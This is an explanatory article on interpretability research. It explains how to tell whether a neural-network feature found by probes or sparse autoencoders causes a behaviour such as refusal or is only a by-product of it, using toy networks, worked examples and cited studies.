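# Epiphenomenal features and causal mechanisms in neural networks

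## What do researchers measure when they say a feature tracks a behaviour?

An epiphenomenal feature of a neural network is a pattern of internal activity that varies with a behaviour of the network but does not help cause it. The term comes from philosophy, where an epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no influence on the process it accompanies. The idea matters in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because many findings in the field begin as correlations. For example, some internal quantity might be high when a language model refuses a request and low when it complies. That quantity may be part of the mechanism that produces the refusal, or it may be a by-product of a refusal already determined by other parts of the network.

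Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count the squares and rectangles in simple images, each containing one to ten objects, until it made no errors. They then trained a small classifier to recover the total count from the network's internal activity at image positions that contained an object. In the last layers, the classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time. Since the network never miscounted, a classifier that recovered the count also predicted the network's answer. Yet when Huang and Chang overwrote an object's activity with activity from an image that held a different number of objects, the network's answer stayed the same.

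### The forward pass

The counting network is a transformer, the same architecture used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from the current contents of the stream and adds it on. If h is the stream after a given layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

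hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the update from the layer's attention module and mₖ the update from its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this equation to show that the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the sum of all the updates so far.

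Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. In a model that generates text, it computes weights for each position over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. The stream at a prompt's final token can therefore hold information from anywhere in the prompt, while the stream at the first token holds nothing about what follows.

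A last linear layer converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The program exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. It draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

When a behaviour is a choice between two answers, researchers often measure it as the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. If they subtract the logit of False from the logit of True, a difference of zero means the two are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means True has about 88 percent of their combined probability. Refusal is harder to score because it takes a whole reply, which a person or a program has to classify.

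Each layer adds to the residual stream, so old information stays there unless a later update cancels it. By-products can arise in this way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises research showing that the residual stream contains much more information than the model's next-token predictions reveal. In the counting network, the answer comes from a separate summary position. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary reading, that attention in the last layers no longer carries the count there from the object positions. The count is still present at the object positions but, on that reading, has no remaining route to the output.

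### Features as numbers

In the broad sense, a feature is any property of a network's internal activity that has a value on each input. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. The broader sense is more useful when we don't yet know whether a feature has a causal effect.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, whose value is its activation. But individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also use directions in activation space. They compute the value of a feature along a direction by projection, which means multiplying the activation vector and the direction coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results.

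Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6), a unit vector. On one prompt the stream is (3, 1), so the feature's value is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. On a second prompt the stream is (1, −2), and the value is 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4. If the model refuses the first prompt and complies with the second, and the same pattern holds over a few hundred other prompts, researchers will say that the feature tracks refusal. Reading only the first coordinate is the same as using the direction (1, 0), which gives values of 3 and 1.

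Researchers have to choose the direction, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many candidates without needing labels. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. For each unit, its encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant and, in the basic design, sets negative results to zero. With weights (0.8, 0.6) and a constant of −1, a unit would take the value 2.0 on the first prompt above and zero on the second. Each unit also has its own direction. The SAE multiplies each direction by its unit's value and adds the results to approximately rebuild the original activation. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and unit activity, and the second penalty keeps most units at zero on any one input.

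The units are initially unlabelled. To label one, researchers or automated pipelines collect the inputs on which it is most active and infer what those inputs have in common. A label such as "refusal" on an SAE unit therefore begins as a summary of a correlation.

### Training a probe

To build a probe, researchers choose a label and find the direction that correlates with it. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers had been training classifiers to infer from recordings of brain activity what a person was seeing.

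To probe a language model for refusal, a researcher runs it on a set of prompts and, for each one, saves the residual stream at one layer and one position and records whether the model refused. The researcher then fits a classifier to these pairs of activations and outcomes. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the saved activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and a squashing function turns the result into a probability. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

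Since w is a direction, every linear probe defines a feature. Another method takes less computation because it doesn't fit a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs that a model's attempt at a problem is correct, subtracts the average activation over failing attempts from the average over passing ones, and scores each attempt by its projection onto the difference.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", and it can make a probe look better than it is when one outcome is rare. If a model refuses 5 prompts in 100, a probe that always predicts compliance is 95 percent accurate. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative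 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose three refused prompts score 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and two answered prompts score 0.9 and −0.4. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a refused prompt with an answered one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off of zero, the accuracy is 80 percent. Raising the cut-off to 2 lowers the accuracy to 60 percent but does not change the AUROC.

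A probe's score measures how well it predicts its label, which may not be the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, in a model instructed to answer wrongly. The model's own True-or-False answers were correct only 40 percent of the time, so the probe was nearly perfect at predicting whether a statement was true but far from it at predicting the model's answer. Ablating the 16 SAE features most aligned with the probe changed only about 6 percent of answers.

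A high score shows that the information is decodable, which means a probe can recover it from the activations. But a sufficiently flexible probe can do much of the computation itself. Neuroscientists illustrate this problem with "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. One safeguard is to keep the probe linear. Another, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

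Researchers can also use the AUROC to score a model's own output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) applied it to probes and logit margins in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at successive stages of training. At every model size, probes on the residual stream reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest copy tested. The AUROC of the largest model's logit margin began at 0.524, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only in the final copy. So for most of training, probes could read an answer from the residual stream that the model's output barely reflected.

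### Changing an activation

Researchers have three standard ways to alter a feature while the model runs.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the formula h − (h·u)u for an activation h and a unit vector u, which sets the component of h along u to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction u to the activations h, giving h + αu. The magnitude of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets whether the activations move along u or against it.

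Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. It can replace the whole vector at a given layer and position, or only the vector's component along one direction.

The table applies each of them to the first prompt of the earlier example, where the stream is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6).

| Intervention | Stream afterwards | Feature value |
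|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Ablation | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (4.6, 2.2) | 5.0 |
| Patching in the whole vector from the second prompt | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

To ablate an SAE unit, researchers usually subtract the unit's direction, scaled by its current value, from the activation. However the edit is made, they then run the remaining layers from the edited activation and compare the output with that of the unedited run.

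### Observation and intervention

Probe scores and SAE labels come from observing a network as it runs. They support claims like "when this value is high, the model usually refuses". An intervention supports claims like "when a researcher makes this value high, the model refuses more often". Statisticians write the first as P(refusal | value is high) and the second as P(refusal | do(value is high)), where "do" means that someone set the value from outside.

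The two probabilities can differ widely, however accurate the probe is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so a probe's accuracy does not show which direction, if any, the network uses. In Xun's experiments, steering along the directions the probes found had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage.

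Neuroscientists face the same problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) count causal manipulation among the methods shared by research on brains and research on artificial networks, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that manipulations of brains are typically less precise. An electrode or a drug affects many cells at once, most of the brain's activity goes unrecorded, and the brain has changed by the next trial.

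A trained network's weights do not change between runs, so the same input gives the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Randomness enters only when the program samples a token. A researcher can save every activation, set any of them to any number, and rerun the network with everything upstream of the edit unchanged. Any difference in the output is then an effect of the edit. This access doesn't amount to understanding the network. He et al. note that even a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

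Exact reruns let researchers repeat the same experiment at one layer after another. Huang and Chang did this with their swap in the counting network, copying the activity of a single object from a picture of two objects into the network's run on a picture of one. The swap had no effect in the last layers, even though probes could recover the count from the object positions there. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, the swap changed the network's answer from one to two.

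## What separates a cause of a behaviour from a by-product of it?

Huang and Chang could not have determined from probe scores alone at which layers the object positions in their counting network affected the answer, because a correlation can arise in several ways. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a third quantity causes both.

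When a language model produces a single token, the token can't have caused the feature, because the feature took its value earlier in the forward pass. So either the feature helps cause the behaviour or the two share a cause. In a longer reply, the behaviour can also cause the feature, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input. A feature that is active halfway through a refusal may just be a response to the words "I can't help".

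Weichwald and colleagues define causes by intervention: X is a cause of Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) changes with x.

### Where a correlate can sit

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, explain causal models with the example of employees who may or may not bring an umbrella to work. The weather affects the forecast, and both affect the employees' choices. The weather is an upstream cause. The forecast is a mediator, because part of the weather's effect passes through it. To measure that part, imagine forcing the weather station to forecast sun on rainy days, and compute

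E[umbrella | rain] − E[umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

where E stands for an average. If 80 percent of employees normally bring umbrellas in the rain, and 30 percent do so when the station wrongly forecasts sun, the forecast accounts for 50 percentage points.

To describe how a language model refuses a request, we need one more element, the decision. This is the internal state that determines whether the model refuses. Changing this state changes the behaviour, and the rest of the computation carries out the decision. An upstream cause is a feature that the decision depends on, such as one that responds to dangerous content in the prompt. All activity in the network comes from the prompt, so any feature that affects the behaviour is a mediator between prompt and output, whether it comes before or after the decision.

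A downstream readout is a feature that the model's decision activates. Later layers compute from a residual stream that already contains the decision, so the decision can activate features in those layers.

Other correlates neither cause the decision nor result from it. The word "explosive" in a prompt might activate a chemistry feature and separately lead to a refusal. The chemistry feature would then predict refusal because both have the same cause.

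A feature can also be an unused copy of information in the input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses this possibility for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the board state from the model's activations. But the activations might only store the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from that list. When researchers edited the board state in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which is strong evidence that the model uses the state the probes found.

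Finally, the correlation may be an artefact of the researcher's examples or labels. If every refused prompt in a dataset ends with a question mark and no answered prompt does, a punctuation feature will separate the two groups perfectly. If an automated grader counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal, an apology feature will correlate more strongly with the grader's labels than with actual refusals.

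### A perfect probe on an inert unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which anyone can check these relations by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and returns their sum. The digits feed three units:

n₁ = i + j

n₂ = i + j + k

n₃ = k

The output weight is 1 for n₂ and 0 for the other two units. With the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, so the output is 9. A probe can recover i + j perfectly by copying the value of n₁. Yet setting n₁ to 0 leaves the output at 9, whereas setting n₂ to 0 changes it to 0.

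The inert units also correlate with the output. If all 1,000 possible inputs are equally likely, the correlation with the output is about 0.82 for n₁ and 0.58 for n₃. Selecting inputs can create further correlations. n₁ and n₃ are independent across all inputs, but if a researcher keeps only the inputs that add up to 9, each determines the other. Weichwald and colleagues describe the general rule that two independent causes become dependent once their joint effect is held fixed.

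The output does depend on i + j, since raising i from 2 to 3 raises the sum from 9 to 10. But this effect passes through n₂, so the copy of i + j in n₁ does not affect the output. Therefore, even when a model responds to some property of its input and a probe can recover that property, the probe may not have found the state the model uses.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a real model. It studies the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after cashing out at a loss than after a loss that exists only on paper. The language models' choices varied with the wording of the prompt, though not in the way human choices do. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, a linear probe at layer 18 recovered whether the outcome was realised, even on new prompts. But steering along the probe's direction did not reliably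 change the model's choices, which is evidence against that direction causing them at that layer. Gemma might still use the same information in another form, just as the adding network uses i + j through n₂.

### Adding a decision

The adding network makes no decision, so this extension, which is not in the paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, adds one. A unit d is 1 when n₂ is greater than 10 and 0 otherwise. The behaviour y, which is now the network's output, copies d. A side unit r also copies d, but nothing takes r as input.

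On the input (5, 4, 3), the sum is 12, so d, y and r are all 1. On (2, 3, 4), the sum is 9 and all three are 0. The side unit r matches the behaviour y on every possible input, so its AUROC is 1.0. On (5, 4, 3), setting r to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting d to 0 instead changes both y and r to 0.

Two quantities describe the difference. For a feature F, a behaviour B and a decision D, they are

effect of the feature on the behaviour = E[B | do(F = high)] − E[B | do(F = low)]

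effect of the decision on the feature = E[F | do(D = 1)] − E[F | do(D = 0)]

where "high" and "low" are two values the feature takes in ordinary runs. For r, the effect on the behaviour is 0 and the effect of the decision is 1. For n₂, with 12 as the high value and 9 as the low one, the effect on the behaviour is 1 and the effect of the decision is 0.

| Position of the feature | Example in the extended network | Feature affects behaviour? | Decision affects feature? |
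|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream cause | n₂ | Yes | No |
| Mediator after the decision | r, if y copies r instead of d | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream readout that nothing uses | r, if y copies d | No | Yes |
| Side effect of a shared cause | n₁ | No | No |
| Unused copy of input information | n₃ | No | No |
| Artefact of the examples or labels | A unit storing an irrelevant fourth digit | No | No |

The last three rows have the same pattern, so telling them apart takes other evidence. An artefact of selection disappears when the researcher draws a new sample without the bias. For instance, if the irrelevant fourth digit is by chance even in all the examples with large sums, its unit will predict y in that sample but not in a balanced one. The correlations of n₁ and n₃ with y would remain, because both units depend on digits that also determine the sum. The network has to add i and j to get n₁, while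 n₃ only repeats a digit, but the boundary between these two kinds of by-product is less sharp because most features in a large network lie somewhere between a computation and a copy.

The table lists r twice because a state that comes after the decision can still produce the output. Suppose someone rewires the network so that y copies r instead of d. The decision then affects the output only through r. Every unit still has the same value as before on every input, so we can't distinguish the two versions by observing them. We can distinguish them by setting r to 0 on the input (5, 4, 3), because y changes to 0 only in the rewired version.

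A feature can come after the decision and still have an effect. The feature r comes after the decision in both wirings, but it has an effect only in the new one. Similarly, a refusal feature could be a consequence of the model's decision to refuse and also the state that later layers use to produce the words of the refusal. Removing it would then stop the refusal, and adding it would cause one, even though an earlier state had determined the choice.

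In the rewired network, such tests give the same results for r as for d. Setting either to 0 turns the behaviour off when the sum is large, and setting either to 1 turns it on when the sum is small. They differ in that setting d changes r, but setting r does not change d. In a real model we don't know in advance which state is d, so the effect of the decision on a feature is the harder of the two quantities to measure.

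Weichwald and colleagues point out that a cause can be direct relative to one set of variables and indirect relative to a larger one. In the rewired network, a researcher who recorded only d and y would draw an arrow straight from one to the other, but a researcher who also recorded r would place it between them.

### Two meanings of "readout"

Researchers use the word "readout" both for a state that the network itself computes from its decision, like r, and for the output of a probe, which the researcher computes from saved activations.

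A probe is not part of the network, so its output has no effect on the behaviour unless an engineer connects it to something like a filter that blocks replies. The output also doesn't show where the network makes its decision. In the extended network, a probe could predict y perfectly from n₂ (an upstream cause), d (the decision) or r (a downstream readout). Being able to read out the decision at a layer therefore does not imply that the network contains a unit like r.

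*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to a model's logits. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, ablating the features that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the model's most likely next token for any of the four concepts tested. Ablating the features that contributed only to the logits changed that token every time and left the probe's score close to its original value.

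The group of features that fed only the logits was on average almost twice as large, but it was smaller in at least one comparison, so size alone can't explain the contrast. For truthfulness, the probe was barely better than guessing, and ablating its few features had no measurable effect even on the probe's own score. The tracing method picked features because they appeared to serve one target and not the other, so the experiment confirms that such features exist and that the tracing found them, but it can't show how common they are.

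A probe's accuracy also depends on its own training. Jin and Rinard separated the language model's contribution from the probe's by keeping the model fixed and changing the labels. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, then trained probes to recover the robot's position at intermediate steps. For comparison, they also trained and tested probes on positions computed under alternative rules for the commands. If the alternative is no harder to learn and the probes still do worse on it, the difference must come from what the model learned.

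Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects the two meanings of "readout" by treating probes as stand-ins for the later layers of the network. A researcher who saves activations at some layer does not know how the later layers decode them, so a probe is a guess about that decoding. Some guesses are more plausible than others. For example, if the later layers can only perform linear operations on the activation, a nonlinear probe is a poor stand-in for them.

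### Which behaviour, which inputs, which features

Whether a feature is a by-product depends on the behaviour in question. In the adding network, n₁ has no effect on the sum, but if someone added a second output that reported i + j, n₁ could be a cause of that output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make a similar point about a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to finding the way through, but it matters if the rat can climb out. They also separate effects on behaviour from effects on other parts of the system. The memory system uses neurons that hold something in working memory, even if that memory never affects any action.

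Whether a feature is a cause or a by-product can also depend on the inputs. Suppose y is 1 whenever d or r is 1, with r still copying d. Setting r to 1 then turns the behaviour on for every input whose sum is 10 or less, but makes no difference for larger sums, where d has already turned it on. A researcher who tested only large sums would call r a by-product. Of all 1,000 inputs, 283 have sums of 10 or less, so the average effect of changing r from 0 to 1 is 0.283.

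An average effect between 0 and 1 can come from a feature that determines the output on some inputs and has no effect on others. The effect can also be small on every input. For example, lowering a logit difference from 2 to 1.7 reduces the share of True from about 88 percent to 85 percent, but True remains the more likely answer. Counting changed answers would show no effect here, while measuring logits would show a small one.

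*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. Setting B₁ to 0 makes it equal to B₂ and changes C to 1, so B₁ is a cause of the output.

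They also consider a circuit with variables D₁ and D₂, which translate one-to-one into B₁ and B₂. D₁ equals B₁, D₂ is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal, and the output copies D₂. On the same input, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0. Setting D₁ to 0 while keeping D₂ at 0 doesn't change the output, so D₁ is a by-product, even though it equals B₁ on every input.

The two results differ because the interventions hold different things fixed. Changing B₁ alone keeps B₂ fixed, but changing D₁ with D₂ fixed changes B₁ and B₂ together, and the two changes cancel out. Researchers also choose what to hold fixed when they edit activations. Ablating a direction keeps the perpendicular part of the activation fixed, while subtracting an SAE unit's contribution keeps the other units' contributions fixed. These edits can differ even if the direction and the unit track the same concept.

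This problem arises in trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard report on a network that learned a version of the matching task. An earlier study found no groups of neurons that played the roles of B₁ and B₂. Researchers found the two variables only after rotating the activation space, which replaces individual neurons with combinations of them. Someone who hadn't rotated the space might have concluded that the network didn't use these variables.

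### When does information count as used?

Philosophers have long debated when an internal state represents something rather than just correlating with it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a map of Toronto as an example. The map carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. If someone uses the map to find their way, only the information about the streets affects what they do. If they use it to soak up spilled milk, neither kind of information does. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature of the world if the state carries information about that feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

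Harding similarly requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information in its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. The extended network with its original wiring shows why the last condition is useful. Setting d to 1 on the input (2, 3, 4) makes the network behave as if the sum were greater than 10, so d can be wrong in a way that explains an error. Setting r to 1 on the same input also makes its value false, but causes no error.

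Harding's test of whether a model uses a piece of information requires an edit that makes that information less available to every plausible probe while leaving other information intact. Harding gives the example of a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". An edit meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence structure. If the model then no longer clearly favoured "waves" over "wave", a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been relying on information about number.

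Some philosophers tie representation to successful behaviour. Yetman objects that someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but is still using a map. Similarly, a model instructed to answer wrongly could use an accurate feature for truth to pick the false answer, so a feature can carry correct information and still cause mistakes.

Some researchers say a state can represent something even if the system never uses it. Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways of working with representations. In the most permissive, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format other parts of the system could use. The strictest requires the state to actually play a causal role. The unit n₁ represents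 i + j in the first two senses but not the third. Two researchers might therefore disagree about whether n₁ "represents" i + j while agreeing about what every possible edit would do. Only the strictest sense is relevant to whether a feature causes a behaviour.

### What observations and interventions can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting claims about models into three levels, and explains them using refusal as the example.

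Observational evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer's activations, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both those activations and the behaviour.

Interventional evidence supports a claim about how a particular edit changes a model's responses to the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

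Counterfactual claims concern a particular case, such as what change in the activations would have made a model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They accept that rerunning the same prompt with an edited activation gives a result that holds for that forward pass, but the result does not automatically carry over to other prompts. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" does not specify an edit, because many different changes to the activations could count as recognising harm, and they might lead to different replies.

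In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Papers often described probe results with verbs that suggest a causal role. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The figure also depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use in a purely statistical sense.

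An intervention can show that a feature affects a behaviour without showing what the feature does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. In the rewired network, n₂, d and r can each switch the behaviour on or off, but n₂ holds the sum, d compares it with 10 and r passes the result along. To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform and predicting which other quantities should and should not change when it is edited. On the input (5, 4, 3), lowering n₂ from 12 to 11 should change nothing else, and lowering it to 10 should turn off d, r and y. Setting d to 0 should turn off r and y but leave n₂ at 12, and setting r to 0 should turn off only y.

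## How can a feature become active as a consequence of a decision?

The side unit r in the toy network was built to copy the decision. A trained transformer learns its connections instead, but its architecture still limits where the consequences of a decision can appear.

### Which states a decision can reach

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the residual stream at layer k and position i as a function of the layer below:

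r(k, i) = f(r(k−1, 1), …, r(k−1, i))

Here f is the computation that layer k performs. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that a state can depend on any lower layer at the same or an earlier position. It can't depend on a higher layer at its own position or on anything at a later position. Higher layers at earlier positions can affect it only through text the model has already written.

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and a model determines its answer at layer 20 of position 50. The program then samples a token and feeds it back in at position 51.

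| State | Can the decision affect it? |
|---|---|
| Layer 10, position 50 | No |
| Layer 30, position 49 | No |
| Layer 30, position 50 | Yes, through the residual stream |
| Layer 10, position 51 | Yes, but only through the sampled token |
| Layer 30, position 51 | Yes, through the sampled token and through attention to position 50 |

At position 50, a layer-10 feature that tracks the answer therefore can't be a consequence of that decision, but at position 51 it can, because the new token enters the network at the first layer. A researcher who averages the feature's value over a whole reply mixes the two cases.

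The rule assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in the positions of a reply over several passes, in an order that can vary, so even text displayed before an answer can be a consequence of it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gives an example in which the answer was the seventh token fixed, although it appeared after the reasoning on the page. On short mathematics problems, two LLaDA models filled in most of the reasoning after fixing the answer, while Dream-7B usually fixed the answer last.

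### Routes from a decision to a feature

Later layers can compute further consequences of a choice that earlier layers have determined. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime, and by layer 20 the residual stream at the last prompt token already determines the answer, "no". Later layers might then activate one feature for a capital N and another for an upcoming explanation. Both would correlate with the answer. The capital-N feature could help produce the word "No", which would make it a mediator. The explanation feature might have no effect on that word, though later positions could use it when the model writes the explanation.

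A feature can also become active when a model reads back its own answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in trivia answers it had already given. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, but steering at the position that produces the answer's first token did not. By blocking attention between positions, the researchers found that information moves from the answer's tokens to the line break, and later from there to the position where the model writes its rating. The confidence feature is thus a consequence of the answer and a cause of the rating. It can't have affected the answer, which was already in the text.

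When a model processes text it has already written, the resulting activations can mislead a researcher looking for the reasons behind its choice. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason about whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. After the reasoning, probes for the kind of help the conversation needed agreed more closely with the model's written reason than with the correct one. This agreement doesn't show that the written reason was the real one, because the activations at that point also contain information from the text just written. The agreement largely disappeared when Mendi and Bent probed before the reasoning began.

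Third, a feature can become active because the model is about to write the word it represents, since the residual stream at the current position has to contain enough information to select the next token. Suppose a model is working through a detective puzzle and its final answer will be Alice. Just before it writes "Bob had no key", a probe for names should find Bob. If the next name were Alice instead, the probe would seem to reveal the solution, even if the model was only about to mention her as one of several suspects.

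Finally, information can remain in the residual stream after the network has stopped using it. Suppose layer 20 sets one coordinate of the stream to 4 to record a choice, and the next three layers add 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 to it. After layer 23 the coordinate is 4.2, so a probe can still read the choice, whether or not any later layer uses it.

This persistence is across layers at a single position. The next position starts from a new token, and the information reaches it only if attention copies it there. Traces can therefore fade as the text goes on. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, a probe for the kind of help needed had a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at its end. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29.

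### Why training can leave these traces in place

Language models learn mainly by adjusting their weights to reduce errors in next-token prediction. If a feature affects no prediction, removing it doesn't reduce the error, so training on this objective doesn't directly favor removing it.

Training can also create features that do not help predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal that shapes a state into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the token that immediately follows. Pre-caching comes from later predictions, which can use the state through attention. Circuit sharing comes from predictions that do not use the state. These still affect it because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others.

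The experiment used sequences that begin with random tokens and continue with whichever tokens were most frequent in that opening. During the opening, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help to predict the next one, but normally trained transformers kept track of it anyway. Probes recovered this information much less well from transformers trained with both pre-caching and circuit sharing blocked.

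A transformer trained on Othello games gave a similar result. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the contents of these squares better than chance, though less accurately than the contents of other squares. The estimated influence of the direct signal on these features was indistinguishable from zero, while the estimated influences of pre-caching and circuit sharing were both positive.

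"Useless" here means useless for predicting the next token. A pre-cached feature can still affect the reply later, so it need not be a by-product of the reply as a whole. Even without pre-caching, the features that best serve the present prediction can happen to serve future ones too, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls the "breadcrumbs" explanation. Copies that nothing uses are more likely to come from circuit sharing. Rofin and colleagues studied features of games and text rather than traces of decisions, so applying their account to such traces is an inference, though the mechanism does not depend on what the feature represents.

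### Separating the next name from the final answer

Many studies train a probe to predict a model's final answer from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and treat the probe's success as evidence that the model has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests whether such a probe might instead be detecting the name the model is about to write. Its method, emission-controlled probing, trains two probes of the same type on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model will name and the other to predict its final answer.

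The paper's main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random position, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote out its reasoning and was correct on 98.7 percent of 1,040 attempts, compared with 18 percent expected from guessing.

The probe gives each candidate the score

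s = (Ux) · (Va)

where x is the model's state, a is a vector for the candidate taken from the same model, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Its small size limits how much of the puzzle it could solve by itself.

Han and colleagues used only correct attempts in which the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. From each, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, so the next name always differed from the final answer. These criteria left 353 puzzles.

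| Model | Accuracy for next name (chance) | Accuracy for final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

Chance is higher for the next name because that name is always wrong, so a probe could gain accuracy just by learning to exclude the right candidate. Han and colleagues subtract chance from each accuracy and call the difference between the two results the emission gap. For Qwen3.5-4B, it is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70.

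The timing fits the same explanation. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the final-answer probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who looked only at the peak would find a strong answer signal, but that signal appeared just as the model was about to write the answer.

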